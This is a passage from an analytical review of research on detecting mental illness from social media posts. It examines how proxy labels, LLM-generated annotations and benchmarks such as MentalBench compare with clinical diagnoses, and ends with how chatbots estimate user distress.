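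For psychosis, the seven studies that Lejeune and colleagues reviewed follow the pattern that the 2019 argument predicts. The two that used clinical diagnoses had the most conservative results. One was the 2020 Facebook study from Zucker Hillside, which reached an AUC of 0.76. The other tried to detect relapses, and its most specific model caught only 38% of relapse periods while wrongly flagging 29% of healthy ones. In contrast, a study that compared posts in Reddit's schizophrenia forum with posts in forums on topics such as fitness, jokes and parenting reached an AUC of 0.97. A model can do very well on that task by identifying which forum a post came from. Lejeune and colleagues warn that the seven studies had different aims and that their results cannot be compared. Detecting a relapse in someone known to be ill is a different task from telling patients and healthy people apart.

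A more recent audit has the same weakness as the 2019 study, because several things changed at once. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained language models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The AUC was about 0.98 on posts from the training collection. The researchers set aside the Reddit result for one model that had already learned from the same collection as the Reddit test posts. For the other three, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter, though the one that did best on Reddit had also learned partly from that collection. But the Reddit and Twitter posts had labels for emotions, which the researchers converted into conditions by counting sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. The training posts were also longer, averaging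 118 words against 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter.

Pall and Yadav argue that the conversion did not cause the failure, because the score dropped about as much when they grouped the labels in other ways. But every grouping still started from emotions. If a sad tweet is a poor sign of depression, merging anxiety with stress will not fix that. The audit is good evidence that a score of 0.98 can fall sharply on new data, but it cannot separate the effect of the platform from the effects of text length and label.

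### Is a diagnosis the right standard?

Shani and Stade question the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that the clinical diagnosis is the truth a model should match. They argue that most mental health conditions vary by degree and that a yes-or-no label loses information about severity. People can move above and below the threshold for a diagnosis from week to week, and two people with major depressive disorder may share no symptoms. A model whose prediction differs from the diagnosis might therefore be detecting something real, such as distress that falls just short of the criteria.

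This objection is a weak defense of the proxies in the 2019 study. Its test probably included few borderline cases, because it compared diagnosed patients with screened volunteers. The proxies are yes-or-no labels too, with additional sources of error. Shani and Stade note that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews. They still regard the structured clinical interview, which Ernala and colleagues used, as the best standard.

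The objection applies more strongly to the Patient Model. The patients donated their entire archives, which for some may have included years of posts from before they became ill. The model treated all of these posts as the writing of someone with schizophrenia. Even a confirmed diagnosis doesn't show that the illness was affecting someone when they wrote a particular post.

The case against the proxies is therefore strongest for following an account. The followers' vocabulary and the reversed ranking both suggest that many of the people this proxy labelled as ill were not. For self-reports, the evidence supports the weaker claim that people who announce a diagnosis in public, even truthfully, are probably a poor sample of those who have one. That may explain much of the Self-report Model's failure on patients, but without separate results for each platform, nobody can tell how much of the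 failure came from applying a model trained on Twitter to Facebook.

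## How have researchers responded, and what follows for AI models?

Ernala and colleagues wanted researchers to train and test models on data from people whose diagnoses are known. De Choudhury restates this advice in her 2025 chapter, saying that computer scientists should work more closely with clinicians and build shared datasets from people who agree to donate their posts and clinical information. She also objects that researchers have built most of these models without involving patients or the clinicians who might use them.

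At least one team had already done much of this. In *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) praise a study by Eichstaedt and colleagues that used diagnostic codes in health records to identify people with depression and asked for their consent to examine their Facebook posts. A diagnostic code is less thorough than a structured interview, but it comes from the person's medical care.

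Combining proxies would be cheaper. If someone follows a schizophrenia charity and also says they have the illness, the label is more likely to be right than if they had done only one. McManus and colleagues used a similar rule in 2015, requiring two signs out of three. But people who meet both conditions are probably unusually open about the illness online, so requiring both could make the sample less typical of patients.

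### Did the advice change anything?

Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 that predicted mental health from social media, and counted how each decided who or what to label as a case:

| Source of the label | Studies |
|---|---|
| Human judgement | 27 |
| Community membership, accounts followed or hashtags | 25 |
| Self-disclosure | 17 |
| Screening questionnaires | 14 |
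| Keywords | 10 |
| Labels from earlier research | 9 |
| News reports of suicides | 2 |
| Diagnostic codes in health records | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 75 because 40 studies combined two methods and two combined three. The other 33 relied on their first label without checking it by a second method. The bottom row slightly understates the use of clinical evidence, since at least one of the "human judgement" studies relied on clinical interviews. Still, Chancellor and De Choudhury found no study that discussed which kind of label suited the condition, or how many kinds would be enough.

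A later review of 75 studies cites the 2019 result as a warning about the labels used to predict mental illness from social media. All 75 studies came out before the 2019 paper, so the review shows how common the problem was but not whether the paper changed how researchers worked. De Choudhury co-wrote both the paper and the review, so the review isn't an independent endorsement.

Her chapter is a little inconsistent on this point. She lists the 2017 Twitter study of schizophrenia among research that "further validated" earlier findings, but shortly afterwards describes the 2019 result, which cast doubt on the 2017 study's labels.

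A few researchers have responded by making narrower claims. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 result and say that they do not try to predict anyone's clinical status. They studied 89,605 Reddit posts by 739 people who had each announced a diagnosis, and measured how much distress the posts expressed before and after the announcement. For six of the eight conditions studied, distress in the year before the announcement was highest in the final month.

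That finding could hold even if some of the diagnoses were invented, because it concerns how people write around the time they announce one. The comparisons between conditions are less reliable, because Ma and colleagues still sorted people into groups such as "depression" and "PTSD" (post-traumatic stress disorder) by what they had said about themselves.

### Bigger datasets, similar labels

Other researchers have continued to build large datasets from self-reports. In *SMHD*, an influential earlier example, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) collected the posts of 20,406 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with at least one of nine conditions, including schizophrenia. Their software looked for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with" within 40 characters of the name of a condition.

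The team checked 900 of the matches by hand and found that about 96% reported a diagnosis of the condition in question, but they did not check whether the claims were true.

Cohan and colleagues had a better design than the 2019 study in one respect. They deleted every post that came from a mental health forum or contained words related to mental health, so a classifier could not succeed just by spotting talk about the illness. The task was hard. With at least nine controls for each diagnosed user, the best F1 for schizophrenia was 0.45.

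The deletion rule treated the two groups differently, though. It removed only the posts related to mental health from diagnosed users' histories, but it excluded from the controls anyone who had mentioned mental health even once. The team had found that diagnosed users were more likely to use words like "depressed" in almost every forum, even the one about politics. So the controls were people who had never used such a word in any post, and they may have been unusual in other ways too.

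*MindSET*, by Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025), applies much the same method to newer Reddit data. It covers about 50,000 self-reported cases of seven conditions, but not schizophrenia. The team treats the self-reports as "gold labels" because clinical labels are not available. They cite Chancellor and De Choudhury's review on the dangers of noisy data, but not the 2019 study.

Mankarious and colleagues report that models trained on their dataset beat the previous best results, by as much as 18 points of F1 for autism. But in that comparison their model read all of a person's posts, while the earlier one judged single posts. When they copied the earlier method, the gain for autism was only 6 or 7 points. Either gain might come from cleaner data, as they argue, but it could equally come from groups that are easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to autism.

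Clinical labels seem to be more common outside social media. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets of other text, such as interviews, clinical notes and essays. Judging by the methods listed in the review, about 18 used official diagnostic criteria or a rating scale designed for clinicians. Many of the rest relied on questionnaires, self-reports or annotators' judgement, and some came with no explanation of their labels.

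These datasets are often hard to obtain. According to Puspo and colleagues, none of the freely available English ones came from a clinic. Their review excludes social media, so it can't show whether clinical labels have become more common there since 2018.

### What can a language model learn from a proxy?

Puspo and colleagues suggest that large language models, prompted with official diagnostic criteria, could help label data when clinicians are scarce. These models are far more capable than the logistic regression used in the 2019 study, and can often tell a joke about schizophrenia from a sincere disclosure. But a high score against proxy labels still shows only that a model agrees with those labels.

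A recent study of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, makes the problem unusually easy to see. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) had Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, label 9,988 posts according to whether the writer was disclosing their own mental distress. Two people then labelled 250 of the posts independently and settled their disagreements by discussion:

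| | People: disclosure | People: no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: disclosure | 42 | 110 |
| Language model: no disclosure | 1 | 97 |

The language model found 42 of the 43 real disclosures, a recall of 0.977. But it also flagged 110 other posts, so its precision was only 0.276, about the same as that of the 2017 Twitter classifier on new users. Many of its mistakes were posts about awareness campaigns, messages of support for someone else, and figurative uses of words like "depressing". It agreed with the people on 55.6% of posts. Given how often each side said "disclosure", chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42.9%, so

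$$\kappa = \frac{0.556-0.429}{1-0.429} \approx 0.22.$$

Chhetri and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on the language model's labels. The best one had an F1 of 0.905 in cross-validation, but the labels themselves scored only 0.431 against the people's judgements.

They did not report how well the classifier itself matched the people, but their figures put limits on it. Suppose the labels are wrong at a rate $e$, and the classifier disagrees with the labels at a rate $d$. With only two possible answers, the classifier is wrong whenever the label is wrong and it agrees, or the label is right and it disagrees. Its own error rate must therefore lie between

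$$|e-d| \quad\text{and}\quad e+d.$$

The classifier agreed with the labels on about 91% of posts, but the labels were wrong on roughly 35% of the full dataset, after adjusting for the larger share of flagged posts in the sample of 250. The classifier's accuracy against human judgement was therefore probably between 56% and 74%. Answering "no disclosure" every time would have been right for about 86% of posts.

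By the same arithmetic, the benchmark could rank a better model below a worse one. A system that judged every post exactly as the two people did would agree with the labels only about 65% of the time, far less often than the classifiers that had learned to reproduce Llama's mistakes.

There is also no simple correction, such as telling the language model to be stricter, because the same model made the opposite mistake on a separate set of posts about suicide. It missed 29 of the 65 posts that people had identified as expressing suicidal thoughts, though nearly all the posts it flagged did express them (a precision of 0.947).

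A more capable model than Llama-3-8B would probably produce better labels. The human labels used as the standard were also imperfect, since neither annotator had clinical training and the two often disagreed about mental distress before discussing it (a kappa of 0.595). Both the annotators and the model judged whether a post disclosed distress, which is not enough to diagnose the person who wrote it.

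### Tests with better labels

One alternative is to write cases for which the right diagnosis is known in advance. Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this for *MentalBench*, citing the 2019 study among their reasons for doubting social media data. With a psychiatrist's help, they turned the diagnostic criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules about symptoms, how long they must last, and how disorders differ. For instance, to tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a clinician must check whether psychotic symptoms have persisted on their own for at least two weeks.

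Software then picked combinations of symptoms that fitted the rules, and language models wrote them up as 24,750 fictional cases. The models under test had to choose from four diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, had the highest overall score at 62.7%, but its results varied enormously with the type of case:

| Type of case | Claude Sonnet 4.5, % correct |
|---|---|
| Complete clinical description | 94 |
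| Patchy account in the patient's own words | 91 |
| Two similar disorders, with evidence that rules one out | 75 |
| Two similar disorders, both still possible | 15 |

In the last type, the model had to name both disorders to get any credit, but it usually named only one. Models generally did much better on the third type when the prompt told them to choose a single answer. They therefore had more trouble deciding how many diagnoses the evidence supported than knowing the criteria. Newer models may have improved on this.

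*MentalBench* largely avoids the problem of false labels, because the rules determine the answer before anyone writes the case. But its cases always contain the relevant symptoms. The 2019 test included a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies, and a model could answer every case in *MentalBench* correctly without being any better at recognising that patient.

Another approach is to check a model's scores against several outside measures. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, including De Choudhury, recommend this in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026). They want to know whether a depression score agrees with other measures of depression, can be distinguished from scores for other conditions, and predicts things that matter in a person's life.

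They describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues that did all of this for depression and worry. Gu's team trained models on written answers from 963 people and registered the models before testing them on 145 new people. The scores correlated well with standard questionnaires (0.60 to 0.79) and helped to predict sick leave and visits to health services. However, when the team combined models using the same answers, the scores for depression and worry correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.95. Such a measure may detect that someone is struggling without revealing much about what is wrong. The study also used answers to direct questions, and people's everyday posts can't be expected to be as informative.

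Such thorough checks are still uncommon. Arnaout and colleagues examined 135 mental health papers published over about five years in the main archive of language technology research. Half used only standard technical measures such as accuracy and F1. Slightly more than half had no human evaluation (52% in their table, 54% in their text).

These percentages are a rough guide to quality at best. Arnaout and colleagues put the 2020 study by Harrigian and colleagues and the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues in the "technical measures only" group, even though both tested whether depression models work on other datasets. Human judges would not have exposed the failure of the 2019 proxy models unless they had known which people were patients.

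### When a chatbot judges distress

People now tell chatbots about their problems directly, and the companies that run them have begun to estimate how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

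These labels come from comparing what people typed with definitions that OpenAI developed with clinicians' help, and nobody examined the users. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could change the numbers considerably.

The 2019 result is a good reason not to read the first figure as the share of ChatGPT users who have psychosis. The figure would miss a user with schizophrenia who only asks for recipes, and it might include a novelist writing in the voice of a deluded character.

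But a chatbot usually has to decide how to reply, not whether to diagnose someone. If someone asks how many pills would be fatal, the reply should be careful whether or not the person has a mental illness. The message is direct evidence for that decision but only indirect evidence of a diagnosis. Mistakes also have different consequences. An unnecessarily gentle reply may irritate a novelist doing research, while a wrong entry in a medical record could affect someone for years.

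The 2019 study is therefore directly relevant to chatbots that try to identify who is ill, and much less relevant to those that only try to answer a worrying message well. The second task also has problems with labels. Llama-3-8B, for example, missed 29 suicidal posts on Bluesky. But careful human readers are a more reasonable standard for this task, because the question is about the message itself. Ideally, they would see the whole conversation, which neither the annotators nor the language model could see on Bluesky.

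Even clinicians don't always agree on what makes a good reply. OpenAI reported that the experts who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they had each approved half the answers, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, and the midpoint of that range, 74%, would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.48. The advice to involve clinicians is still sound, but a single clinician's opinion is an unreliable label, and averaging several may hide a real dispute about how to treat someone in distress.

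Researchers can also evaluate replies by asking people whether they feel better afterwards. Arnaout and colleagues describe a project by Sharma and colleagues that used a language model to help people rethink negative thoughts. In a field study with 15,531 participants, most said the exercise had reduced their negative emotions. The team found that the exercise worked less well for teenagers aged 13 to 17, and that simpler, more casual wording helped them. These results are users' own reports, so they don't show that anyone's illness improved. But the team could find and fix the problem for teenagers without guessing anyone's diagnosis.
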